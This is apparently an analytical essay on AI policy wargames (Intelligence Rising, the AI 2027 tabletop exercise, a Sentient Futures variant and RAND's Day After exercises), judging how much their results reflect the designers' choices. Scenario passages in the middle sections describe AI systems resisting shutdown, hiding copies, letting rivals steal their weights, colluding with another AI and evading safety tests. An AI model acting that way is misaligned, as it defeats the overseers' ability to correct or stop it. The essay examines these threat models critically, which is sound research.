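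This finding is about people at the end of a game, and it may not extend to companies. A team that waits in the final round gives up its chance of winning and gains nothing in return, because play is about to stop. Rubel's warning that players become more aggressive when nothing happens after the last move applies here. Continuing the game for two rounds after the first deployment would show whether the same people still refused to wait when they had to deal with the results.

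### Fights over computing power

Computing power became highly contentious in most games. In about a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and these ended with Chinese forces seizing the chip factories.

The original rules shaped this lesson less than they shaped the lesson about racing. Computing power was only one ingredient of "AI talent", and no rule directed anyone to Taiwan. Players brought up the island themselves through policy actions they could choose freely, and the designers added a separate mechanism for computing power at one participant's request. The game therefore showed that people interested in AI policy think of chips as worth fighting over, but not whether Chinese leaders would agree, since the players were reading the same news about chip shortages as everyone else.

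The facilitator decided the consequences of an invasion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that disrupting the supply of chips slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the world less stable. How much it slows progress depends on how many chips other countries can make. The facilitators had assumed that a new factory in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote the paper the date had moved to 2028, and they noted that the real damage could be worse than in their games. Players did not contribute to this estimate, and a study of the chip industry would be a better source for it.

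The authors also draw a broader lesson, that the need for computing power concentrates control over AI in a few companies and states. They support it with facts about Nvidia's software, the rush to buy chips and the partnerships between small AI companies and large ones. These are good reasons to believe it, but they come from outside the games, and a reader who skims the list of "insights" might think the lesson came from the 43 games.

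### Treaties that fall apart

Players agreed to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement. The authors conclude that cooperation is both necessary and very difficult.

Cooperation is necessary largely because, under the rules, everyone loses if a system is unsafe or stability collapses. Avin and colleagues had already reported in February 2020, before any of the 43 games, that a good outcome often required cooperation on safety. The rules also create some of the difficulty in cooperating. Only one team can be three points ahead on a given score, teams can act in secret, and the authors call the game "implicitly" zero-sum.

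When there is a treaty, the facilitator may run a "defection check", asking each party in private whether it will comply or try to cheat. The better the teams have planned their inspections, the harder it is to cheat. The question is fair, because real governments can cheat too. But it comes shortly before the end of the game and suggests cheating to players who had not thought of it.

The result "usually there is at least one defection" is also less damning than it sounds, because four mostly honest players could produce it. If each independently kept its word 80 per cent of the time, all four would do so in only 41 per cent of games (0.8⁴), and at least one would cheat in the other 59 per cent. The paper gives no figures for how often each party cheated or whether good inspections made a difference, both of which a negotiator would want to know.

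The players' choice of allies was better evidence. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams spent most of their time planning together at one table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. The American company teams were much more willing to act behind their government's back. No rule required this, so it is a finding about how the mostly Western players imagine the two countries.

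Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the relevant rule beside several other trends, which makes it fairly easy to tell what came from the designers and what came from the players.

| Reported trend | What the designers or facilitators put in | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly | Two policy actions for every two years, while new AI products keep creating problems | To spend those actions on existing problems |
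| China nationalises companies more easily, often to its advantage | US attempts had to pass extra checks, standing for Congress or the courts | Whether and when to try |
| US elections disrupt long-term plans | A dice roll every two rounds decides who governs | How differently the new president behaves |
| Global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round | Unsolved problems caused by AI reduce the score | Which problems to leave unsolved, and whether to attack |

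The second row matters because the authors recommend that governments explore nationalising AI companies early, in case regulation is not enough. They have other reasons for this advice, including how hard companies find it to coordinate. But policymakers should not give extra weight to how well nationalisation worked for China in the game, since the facilitators' rulings had made it easier there.

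### Attacks by the side that is losing

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The paper calls this "bad losers". Most attacks were on computer systems, some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

From the start, the slides present hard power as a means of "militarised action" and cyber power as a means of hacking other players. The rules for winning also make an attack attractive. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If the team in second place does nothing, it will lose, because the rival wins if the system is safe and everyone loses if it is not. An attack with a one-in-three chance of success gives it some hope. The attack may destroy global stability, but the team has no score to protect because it would lose anyway.

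A real government in second place would still have a country to protect. Whether it attacked would depend on whether it saw its rival's success as total defeat, which the game assumes it would. The paper considers this assumption plausible. It argues that transformative AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, or appear to, and that governments without a guarantee of their future independence would fear for their survival.

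The games were more useful for suggesting what might prevent such an attack. The facilitators came to think that rivals need to agree, before anyone finishes, that the winner will leave the others their autonomy and political systems. They noticed that without such an agreement, even careful work on safety could end in war, because the other side feared living permanently under its opponent's values. Schelling hoped games would produce ideas like this. It identifies a possible cause of war and a possible remedy, and analysts can examine both without relying on the game. The paper begins to do so by asking how anyone could stop a country with transformative AI from breaking its promise.

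### How the facilitators changed their minds

The game affected the views of its three facilitators, who were more exposed to it than anyone else. They write that their worry about a race, and especially about a direct military conflict over AI, has "grown significantly". They have also "grown more accepting" of China winning a race, particularly if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

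Part of this second change rests on a value judgement that people can make without playing a game. Anyone who would rather lose a race than suffer a global catastrophe will prefer a safe Chinese system to a war. The other part rests on how the games went. Chinese government teams tended to take safety seriously, and the games that China won often had low safety risks. Yet most of the people playing China were Americans and Europeans. The paper reports that these players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, that it was unclear whether confident players were accurate, and that even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The responsible China of these games is weak evidence about the government in Beijing, because it was largely created by Western players with an interest in AI safety.

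There is a similar reason to doubt the facilitators' growing fear of war. They had designed a game in which second place is worthless, then spent years watching the runner-up attack in successive versions of it. Even Carroll's students, who imagined an election result only once, changed their forecasts afterward. Running the games may have taught the facilitators something real about how crises escalate, but it also gave them vivid memories of many simulated wars, and they can't tell how much of their fear comes from each.

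A safety dice roll usually decides the ending even when every team has kept to a treaty, and the authors conclude that leaving humanity's survival to chance in this way is unacceptable. The roll represents the designers' uncertainty about whether safety research will work. That uncertainty may be entirely justified, but the game was bound to produce it because the designers built it into the rules.

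### What the game does to players

Facilitators saw players change their minds too. Some came to accept that AI could transform the world, an idea they might have found too speculative to discuss at work. Others learned how easily a rival can upset a plan, or how much depends on computer security. Players who arrived confident in one view of AI progress tended to leave with more respect for the uncertainty. If the facilitators' impression is right, the game can reduce false confidence, whereas a smooth exercise that reassures everyone adds to it.

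Players talked about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early rounds and about catastrophic risks later. The authors take this as a sign that the game broadens people's perspectives, but the technology tree offers a simpler explanation. It starts with modest systems and ends with AGI, so players who respond to the current state of the game will change the subject at about the same time, whatever they believe afterwards.

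The paper also discusses what it calls common misconceptions about the future of AI. Its main example is that players often refused to believe that one company could grow rich enough to control the future. The paper allows that this may be a realistic view of how markets work, but it also suggests that players may lack imagination and cites the East India Company as a precedent. Either reading could be correct. Still, when knowledgeable players reject part of a scenario, a designer should first consider whether the scenario is wrong, and labeling the players' view a misconception makes that harder.

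These observations come from facilitators talking to players during and just after games, and the authors ask readers to treat them as impressions. A separate study, using surveys and interviews, was still under way when they wrote. The CSER page also promises publications based on surveys before and after play, but the team does not appear to have published any results by December 2026. Lara Mani, a researcher at the same centre who contributed to the online version of the game, studies how to communicate about global catastrophic risks. This research has used role-playing games to raise awareness of AI safety, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

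Such surveys could show whether players' beliefs changed, but the change would be hard to interpret. The game is meant to make transformative AI feel more plausible, so its success and vivid-scenario bias would produce the same survey results. To distinguish them, researchers would have to compare players with people who had received the same information without playing.

People outside the team have treated the games as evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. It reports that companies race and that governments falling behind sometimes turn to force, but doesn't mention that the designers gave companies their head start. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. A teacher may reasonably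 use a game to make that argument, but officials who play should know that the argument came before the game.

### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a structured set of policies taken from research on governing advanced AI. They left games with this tree out of their analysis, which keeps the 43 games more alike but means they didn't compare games with and without it. Government teams in the 43 games struggled to think of inventive regulation, and the authors infer that real governments need outside experts early. If teams with a policy tree regulate sooner, part of the earlier teams' trouble may have been that they had half an hour and no set of policies to work from.

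The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now manages the game. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company, has worked with the charity on a successor about AI's effects on science and society. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues describe the successor as a way to make people face the messiness of human decisions. According to SXSW London's programme entry for *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a June 2026 session, the new game can identify risks that traditional methods might miss. An organiser could support this claim about exploration by listing the risks that players raised and the designers had not thought of.

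### The designers' defence

The designers can answer many of these criticisms from their own paper. They write that as designers and facilitators they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they ask other teams to build AI role-plays so that people can compare the results. They also describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. The rules of a teaching game can contain the lesson, just as a flight simulator contains the laws of aerodynamics, but it is a problem when a game's designers report that lesson as something they observed.

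Avin argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that tools can widen the range of futures people consider. Avin and colleagues make a stronger case in their 2020 paper, citing experiments in which groups who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the actual decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in another's position. These experiments support role-play, but they used conflicts whose outcomes the researchers knew, and nobody can yet check a game about transformative AI in that way.

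One of the game's assumptions can be checked against later events, and it held up well. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would consider that progress might outrun their expectations. They also wanted to avoid inventing the political world of 2050 or 2100, which a game with a slower timeline would have required. Avin and colleagues called the fast timeline a limitation and stressed this in every debrief. By 2024 the designers had found, "to our chagrin", that the game's pace was closer to what had happened than their forecasts were.

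This is a good argument for putting uncomfortable assumptions into an exercise. Had the designers kept to their median forecast, they would have prepared people for slower progress than actually occurred. But the game's pace was still an assumption, and the designers would have set the same pace if AI had been about to stall. A player who left a game in 2021 expecting rapid progress was right, but one who expected it only because the game had moved quickly was right for a bad reason. The debriefs gave players the information they needed to avoid this mistake.

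The assumptions about who would matter were less accurate. The designers had concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as occasional shocks, but they acknowledge that small companies later built many of the most innovative systems. They had chosen Microsoft mainly for its investment in OpenAI, expecting the partnership to last, and did not foresee how important OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would become. By March 2025, according to Axios, players could play as OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

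## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI, runs another role-playing game about a race between American and Chinese developers. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI that speeds up its own development could lead to human extinction or leave a few people permanently in control. Early games informed the scenario, and new games now start from it, so agreement between the games and the scenario may be weak evidence that either is accurate.

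### How a session works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the organisers have run the exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The project calls its wargame a tabletop exercise, as Intelligence Rising's designers do theirs.

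Play begins at the point in the scenario dated April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because it is the last in their story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They doubt that governments will intervene heavily before then, or that any company will soon be secure enough to keep Chinese hackers out. After April 2027, they expect governments to consider extreme moves.

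Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man played the whole AI safety community. Adler rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable.

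*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a 2026 session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, calls the facilitator "Reality". The facilitator plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

Outsiders know little more than this about the rules. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer to build an online version, and an interested reader asked whether anyone had written down what the exercise involved. Readers can compare the trends reported from Intelligence Rising with its published rules, but for this exercise the best evidence comes from people who have played it.

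### What the players decide

Most games end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI Futures Project also reports that cyberattacks always occur, someone sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war. In some games the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes over.

The organisers built some of this into the game. Adler explains that the AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so a game reaches superintelligence unless the players stop it. The game also opens just after a successful cyberattack, which makes further attacks an obvious move for everyone.

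Dice rolls can also determine how the game ends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played in November 2024 at a conference called The Curve, several months before the scenario came out. He recounts in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that his game ended well only because the dice had given the AI excellent values. He thought bad values were far more likely in such a situation and would have made the same game end badly. A die roll also decided a power struggle inside the American AI project, after which Mowshowitz switched from playing Sam Altman to playing Elon Musk.

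The players did decide how much to trust the AI. Mowshowitz was surprised by how strong the incentive was for everyone to hand decisions to the AIs and hope for the best. The AIs only had to seem helpful, because anyone who refused their advice expected to lose to a rival who accepted it. This finding is only about people who attend conferences on AI risk. Mowshowitz had heard that the one game with players from national security was more hopeful "in key ways", and he wanted to know whether that would happen again. The project could answer him by publishing its results separately for each kind of group.

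A person also has to play the superintelligence, and Adler admits that his plans in that role were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A cleverer AI might therefore have won a game that the AI's player lost. A win for the AI's player looks more convincing, but the facilitator may have let a vague plan succeed on the assumption that a superintelligence would have found a way to make it work.

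A session in Washington shows how much can depend on this presumption. One player recounts in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that the AI openly turned on people and governments responded by unplugging every AI server in the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. "We lost," the player writes. But the players decided this after the game, when they "largely agreed" that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through hacking, manipulation or "something we'd never even think of".

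Rubel's test is whether a report describes what happened or only what people said. In the game, a shutdown took months and missed a copy, but the defeat was only the players' opinion about what would come next, which they could have formed without playing. The player also suggests that unplugging every AI removed the only systems able to fight the rogue one. That idea deserves study, but the group did not play a second version in which some of those systems stayed on.

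### When the scenario and the games agree

*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people, and on a forecasting company's independent estimates of how fast AI would advance. Hundreds of people also reviewed drafts. Since publication, the scenario has in turn shaped the exercises. Games start from its events and follow its pace, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated Adler's session. The Montreal organisers recommended the scenario as background reading, so players who read it would know two possible endings before the game began.

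Suppose that in several early games the president ignores a warning about a dangerous AI, and the writers put this into their scenario. A year later, someone who has read the scenario plays the president and ignores a similar warning. The player may have copied the scenario, so the new game is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. It would be stronger evidence if the player had never seen the scenario, the facilitator had no stake in it, and the president had a real chance to act on the warning.

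A game cannot confirm the assumptions its organisers built into it. If it starts after China has stolen an American model, it cannot confirm that China will steal one. It also cannot confirm how quickly AI will improve if the organisers set the speed.

Games played before the scenario was published are better evidence for it, because their players could not have read it. They are still not independent of it, since some of the people who designed and ran them later wrote the scenario and could have brought the same expectations to both.

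A game that ends differently from the scenario is more informative than one that ends the same way. If the facilitator helped write the scenario and the players have read it, they reached the different ending despite its influence. The project reports that every game is different, which suggests that the scenario does not dictate everything that follows. But most games end with superintelligence, and the pace toward it was fixed in advance.

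### A worried United States and a worried China

Two variants of the exercise, which shared one player, come close to testing how the set-up affects the outcome. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it also refused to accept American dominance in AI. Everyone else acted roughly as the players would expect in reality, and the AIs won easily.

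The player explained that the United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, the Americans can go back to racing and will probably win, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not persuade even an economic partner such as Brazil to back its counterproposal. A worried China, by contrast, had nothing to offer an American government that did not care about the danger.

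The comparison shows that, under these assumptions, it matters which great power takes the threat seriously. Someone who saw only the first game might have concluded that any one of them doing so would keep humanity safe. Much of the result follows from the computing power each side starts with, and an analyst could have worked it out on paper.

A single run of each variant is weak evidence that the choice of worried government affects who wins. If humans win half of all games in both variants, a human win in the American variant and an AI win in the Chinese one would occur together 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If humans instead win 90 per cent of games in the American variant and 10 per cent in the Chinese one, that pair of results would occur 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The results are therefore about three times more likely under the second hypothesis. Someone who began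 with even odds between the two should now be about 76 per cent sure of the second, which leaves about a 24 per cent chance that the difference was luck.

The two games differed in other ways. The AI's player draws new goals each game from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones. In the Chinese variant, the AI sought power within ethical limits, and the American companies missed this because they tested for flagrant misbehaviour. Play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time, and one organiser thought the Chinese team could have been bolder. A bolder team or different AI goals might have reversed the result.

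The Chinese variant did produce an idea that can be checked without the game. In the game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan became more important because its factories could replace the lost chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month of Taiwanese production rises from 3 per cent of the total to 15 per cent. Taiwan's factories would also become more important without a war if a new kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

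The American variant resembles "Plan A", the policy that the AI Futures Project now recommends in *AI 2040* (2026). Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Tabletop exercises were among the sources for *AI 2040*. A game in which Washington already wants a pause and is able to negotiate one can show what might go wrong afterwards, but not how likely Washington is to want one. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the plan's announcement, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The reader thought the plan assumed that political leaders would share the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and that it overlooked the chance of the government taking over the AI companies.

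The AI Futures Project has a good reason for writing out its policies as stories. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to describe a plausible future in which they help. Trying to write the story can expose a missing step. Finishing it is weaker evidence that the policy would work, because the people who favour the policy also decide how everyone in the story responds to it. Plan A partly acknowledges this by calling itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it does present the plan's effects as predictions.

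### Strategies that no player tried

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it and shuts it down. A reader objected online that such a capable AI would have prepared for this. It could have planted a hidden way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted it shut down. One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in the project's games, but said the players might have lacked imagination. The author agreed that the strategies were plausible, though perhaps risky for the AI, and called the objection the best the team had received.

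A strategy's absence from many games is some evidence that players rarely choose it. If players would choose it for the AI in one game out of ten, the chance that it never appears in 30 independent games is only 4 per cent (0.9³⁰). But only games in which the AI had bad goals and reason to fear a shutdown count. If there were 15 of those, the chance rises to 21 per cent.

Even hundreds of games would only provide an estimate of what human players do in half-hour rounds, but the reader was asking about a system that plans better than they can. Schelling remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. That is true of the players too, so their failure to think of a strategy is poor evidence that a superhuman AI would miss it. If a player does think of a strategy, such as letting a rival steal the weights, it is safer to infer that an AI at least as clever could think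 of it too.

The author's other replies were better because they did not depend on the games, so a critic could examine them directly. One was that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but clumsy at office politics. The other was that the company might make its decision where the AI could not observe it. The reader challenged the second, pointing out that a shutdown would take planning and testing, and that Agent-4 was in charge of the company's computer security.

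*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a later scenario on the project's blog, is built on one of the strategies that players had not tried in the early games. In the scenario, Agent-4 expects a shutdown and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. It then allies with China's leading AI, and later spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments.

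### What has changed since *AI 2027*

Veld's scenario also drops the assumption that one American company is far ahead. OpenBrain now has two rivals, each only a month behind. *AI 2040* likewise does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. A small lead affects what any game can teach about a shutdown, because a president who stops one company must then deal with competitors that are almost as advanced.

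Veld treats the close race and Agent-4's resistance as the two main changes and keeps the timeline fixed so that readers can see their effects. But the scenario also makes three smaller changes: it is somewhat easier to give AI the intended goals, the American government reacts more competently, and persuasion by AI matters more. With five differences, readers can't tell which ones produced the new ending, which is itself only what Veld thinks would follow.

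The project has revised its forecasts several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo, who heads the project, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast a date only slightly earlier.

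The November revision was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before this revision, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

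This is good evidence for the pace that the game assumes, but it came from measurements made at an AI company, not from the exercise. Faster research results also don't make an invasion of Taiwan or a negligent president more likely. Veld also notes that 2027 was never the team's median forecast. They considered 2027 the single most likely year when *AI 2027* appeared, and someone who spends four hours acting out that year could easily miss the difference. The Montreal session had already moved the starting date to January 2028.

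The organisers say that the exercise has helped them and many participants think about how advanced AI might develop, which makes it an exploratory game. The online version is a teaching game. They hope that millions of people will play it and "better understand the dynamics and risks involved", and that it will "convey similar content" to the original. As with Intelligence Rising, if players come away sharing the organisers' view of the risks, that does not confirm the view.

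The AI Futures Project designs the exercise itself and receives most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor. No outside client is asking for a particular answer. But the project also campaigns for policies, and according to its blog, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The pressure that Downes-Martin saw coming from sponsors could therefore come from the organisers' own convictions. However, the project does offer to pay people who disagree with it, with at least $250 for anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

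### A wargame for animal advocates

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the exercise adapted by Sentient Futures, a group that works on the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings. Pairs of players took roles such as governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and animal advocates for four rounds over three hours. The group's *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how it developed the game. Sentient Futures first ran the *AI 2027* exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote its own scenario, tried that at another event, and revised the game for Warsaw.

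The game began in January 2029, with China spreading an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in Africa. In the first round, the US team banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese farms in several African regions, but this had little effect on what people bought. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike and briefly got their way. After the second round, news came that American companies had built AGI, and the government had the strikers fired because AI could now do their work. By the end, the United States and China were close to war.

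Sentient Futures concluded from this that public pressure campaigns do not have enough time to work, that advocates should learn to talk about food security, and that good relations with AI companies had "proved essential" for keeping funding and legitimacy. One participant came away believing that the movement had "a rapidly closing window of opportunity".

The timetable produced much of that urgency. A campaign that needs five years cannot succeed in a game that reaches AGI halfway through an afternoon. No player represented consumers, so someone had to decide how African shoppers would respond to a campaign. The advice about AI companies may be sound, but in the game it depended on employees becoming rich and giving hundreds of millions to the movement. If they had spent the money on themselves, the same session would have supported different advice.

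Both versions of the animal game ended in a confrontation between the United States and China, which participants found striking. Sentient Futures reports the same ending "across all runs", but all of its games derive from an exercise about a race between those two countries. The organisers would now require more of the players' actions to concern animals rather than the race.

In the Warsaw game, a donor tried to assassinate the US president. The next day, a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk. Sentient Futures cites the killing as a reason the game's extreme events felt less implausible. The killing may well have made the game harder to forget, but it is very poor evidence of how realistic the rest of the game was, because the two attacks had different targets and causes.

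The players learned more reliable lessons about themselves. One wrote that the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" and that perhaps nobody had done proper strategy work beforehand. Several teams confused specialised AI tools with AGI and tried to plan campaigns with software built for developing meat substitutes. The players were real leaders of the movement, and they can fix both problems even if events in the exercise, such as China exporting a chicken farm, never happen.

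Sentient Futures says its results are a starting point for discussion, not a prediction, and it has published the scenario, cards and slides so that others can run the game. Another group could keep the same farms and advocates, leave out the race between the great powers, and see which parts of the strategy still seem wise.

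## RAND's "Day After" exercises for officials

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, a group of officials and experts plays a committee that advises the head of government. They hear about a crisis in stages that the designers wrote beforehand, and recommend a response at each stage. No opponent responds to their moves. The next stage is the same whatever they recommend, whereas players of Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise can change what happens next.

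The designers of a "Day After" exercise influence its lessons by choosing the crisis and the facilitator's questions, even though the exercise has no winner and so no result for an umpire to rig. In RAND's recent AI exercises, several of the main findings were answers to questions the designers had asked. Other findings came from the players themselves, and some of these are more useful even though fewer groups raised them.

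### Why RAND chose a fixed story

RAND used the method in the early 1990s for a study of nuclear proliferation that the US Air Force paid for. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes three steps. Groups of 6 to 12 people first advised a president on "the day of" a crisis, such as the Soviet Union losing central control of its nuclear arsenal. They then moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered what could have prevented it. At each step, the group wrote a memo to the president.

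The team had considered a game in which a second group of players acted as a new nuclear power. It rejected the idea partly because each game might take a different course, which would make it hard to compare what the groups decided. With a fixed story, if two groups hear the same news and one wants to negotiate while the other wants to bomb, the opponent's moves cannot explain the difference. But a fixed story leaves out the misunderstandings between opposing sides, which Schelling valued most in games.

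The team also rejected a questionnaire, because the answers would depend too much on the wording and the percentages would look more precise than they were. Responses in an exercise also depend on wording, since a crisis scenario is in effect a very long question. Millot and colleagues did not claim statistical relevance, but they believed their 239 participants had shown them the main schools of thought in Washington, which is the kind of conclusion the method can support.

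In 1995 RAND adapted the method for the Pentagon to study attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a scenario in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and attacks American networks. The designers admit that they deliberately packed the "high end" version of every threat they had come across into one short period. As play went on, the participants almost always came to see the danger as graver, and so did the designers. The designers attribute this to finding more and more problems without solutions. That is plausible, but a scenario with every threat at its worst would probably have alarmed people even if it had taught them nothing about how likely the threats were.

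The designers also supplied one of the solutions during the exercise, a "minimum essential information infrastructure" made up of core systems, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country running during an attack. Participants found the idea very attractive but were unsure how to achieve it, and RAND recommended studying whether it was feasible. Their approval showed that the idea appealed to senior officials and executives, but not that they would have thought of it themselves or preferred it to an alternative they hadn't been offered.

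### Robot Insurgency

RAND's current series is about artificial general intelligence, which RAND treats as a possible technology without a settled definition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Players took the roles of senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

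In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

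The four groups had 50 members. Seven were current or former principals, meaning very senior officials, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. In the third, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none had been a principal. RAND wanted a wide range of backgrounds because nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis would require, but the report attributes most findings to "participants". When a participant says that no one in government has the authority to switch off a company's robots, readers usually can't tell whether the speaker is a former deputy secretary who may know this from experience or a junior analyst who may be guessing.

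The players' most prominent request was for a quick way to identify the attacker. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. The table compares this and other findings with what the designers had presented to the players.

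| What players said the government needs | What the exercise supplied | Source of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A quick way to identify the attacker | Turn 1 hid the attacker and asked how to respond to the uncertainty | Prompted, but the players worked out why their plans for China and for an AI conflicted |
| Warning of further attacks | Turn 1 asked how to prevent future attacks | Prompted |
| A way to shut down selected machines | In the scenario, the government considers shutting down digital systems | Prompted, but the players doubted that the government could do it |
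| An understanding of a rogue AI's motives | The agents were silent and had no known motives | Prompted |
| A response plan written in advance | The study set out to learn which plans people wanted | Largely prompted |
| A message for the public (two runs) | No listed question mentioned the public | From the players |
| Communications that the AI has not compromised (one run) | The agents had spread through digital systems, but no listed question concerned communications | From the players |

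All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, while only one asked whether its telephones would work. These counts don't show which subject was more important, because the designers had hidden the attacker's identity and then asked about it. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes a cyber exercise in which teams had only 10 to 20 minutes to prepare a briefing. Its organisers instead stipulated that intelligence agencies were highly confident about who had attacked, to save time. The teams moved on to proposals and had little reason to ask for better ways of identifying attackers.

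Only one group noticed that its plans relied on coordinating with companies and foreign governments over networks that the AI had probably compromised. The point is still useful, because a government can check how far its plans depend on public networks without believing anything else in the story. In discussions of the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group that discussed this reached agreement, so officials could disagree about it in a real crisis too.

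Some of the players' other ideas are harder to trace. The designers gave the players possible courses of action, as a president's staff would, and changed these options slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues do not reproduce the options, so a reader can't tell whether the players thought of a confidential channel to Beijing themselves or picked it from a list.

The note-takers also had instructions to look for key issues, capabilities that players wanted and "playbooks" that someone should write, including any that the discussion only implied. Such notes will almost always list what the government lacks, and are less likely to include the view that its existing powers are good enough.

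### Different crises, different priorities

In RAND's other reports in the series, the players' priorities closely follow the scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in the Viral Uplift volume of *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times, with 119 people. Their players' highest priority was better disease surveillance. In the scenario used by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in the volume on Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build general AI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it already. Those players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims. Each group's request was sensible for its own crisis, but a government can't tell from these requests which capability to fund first.

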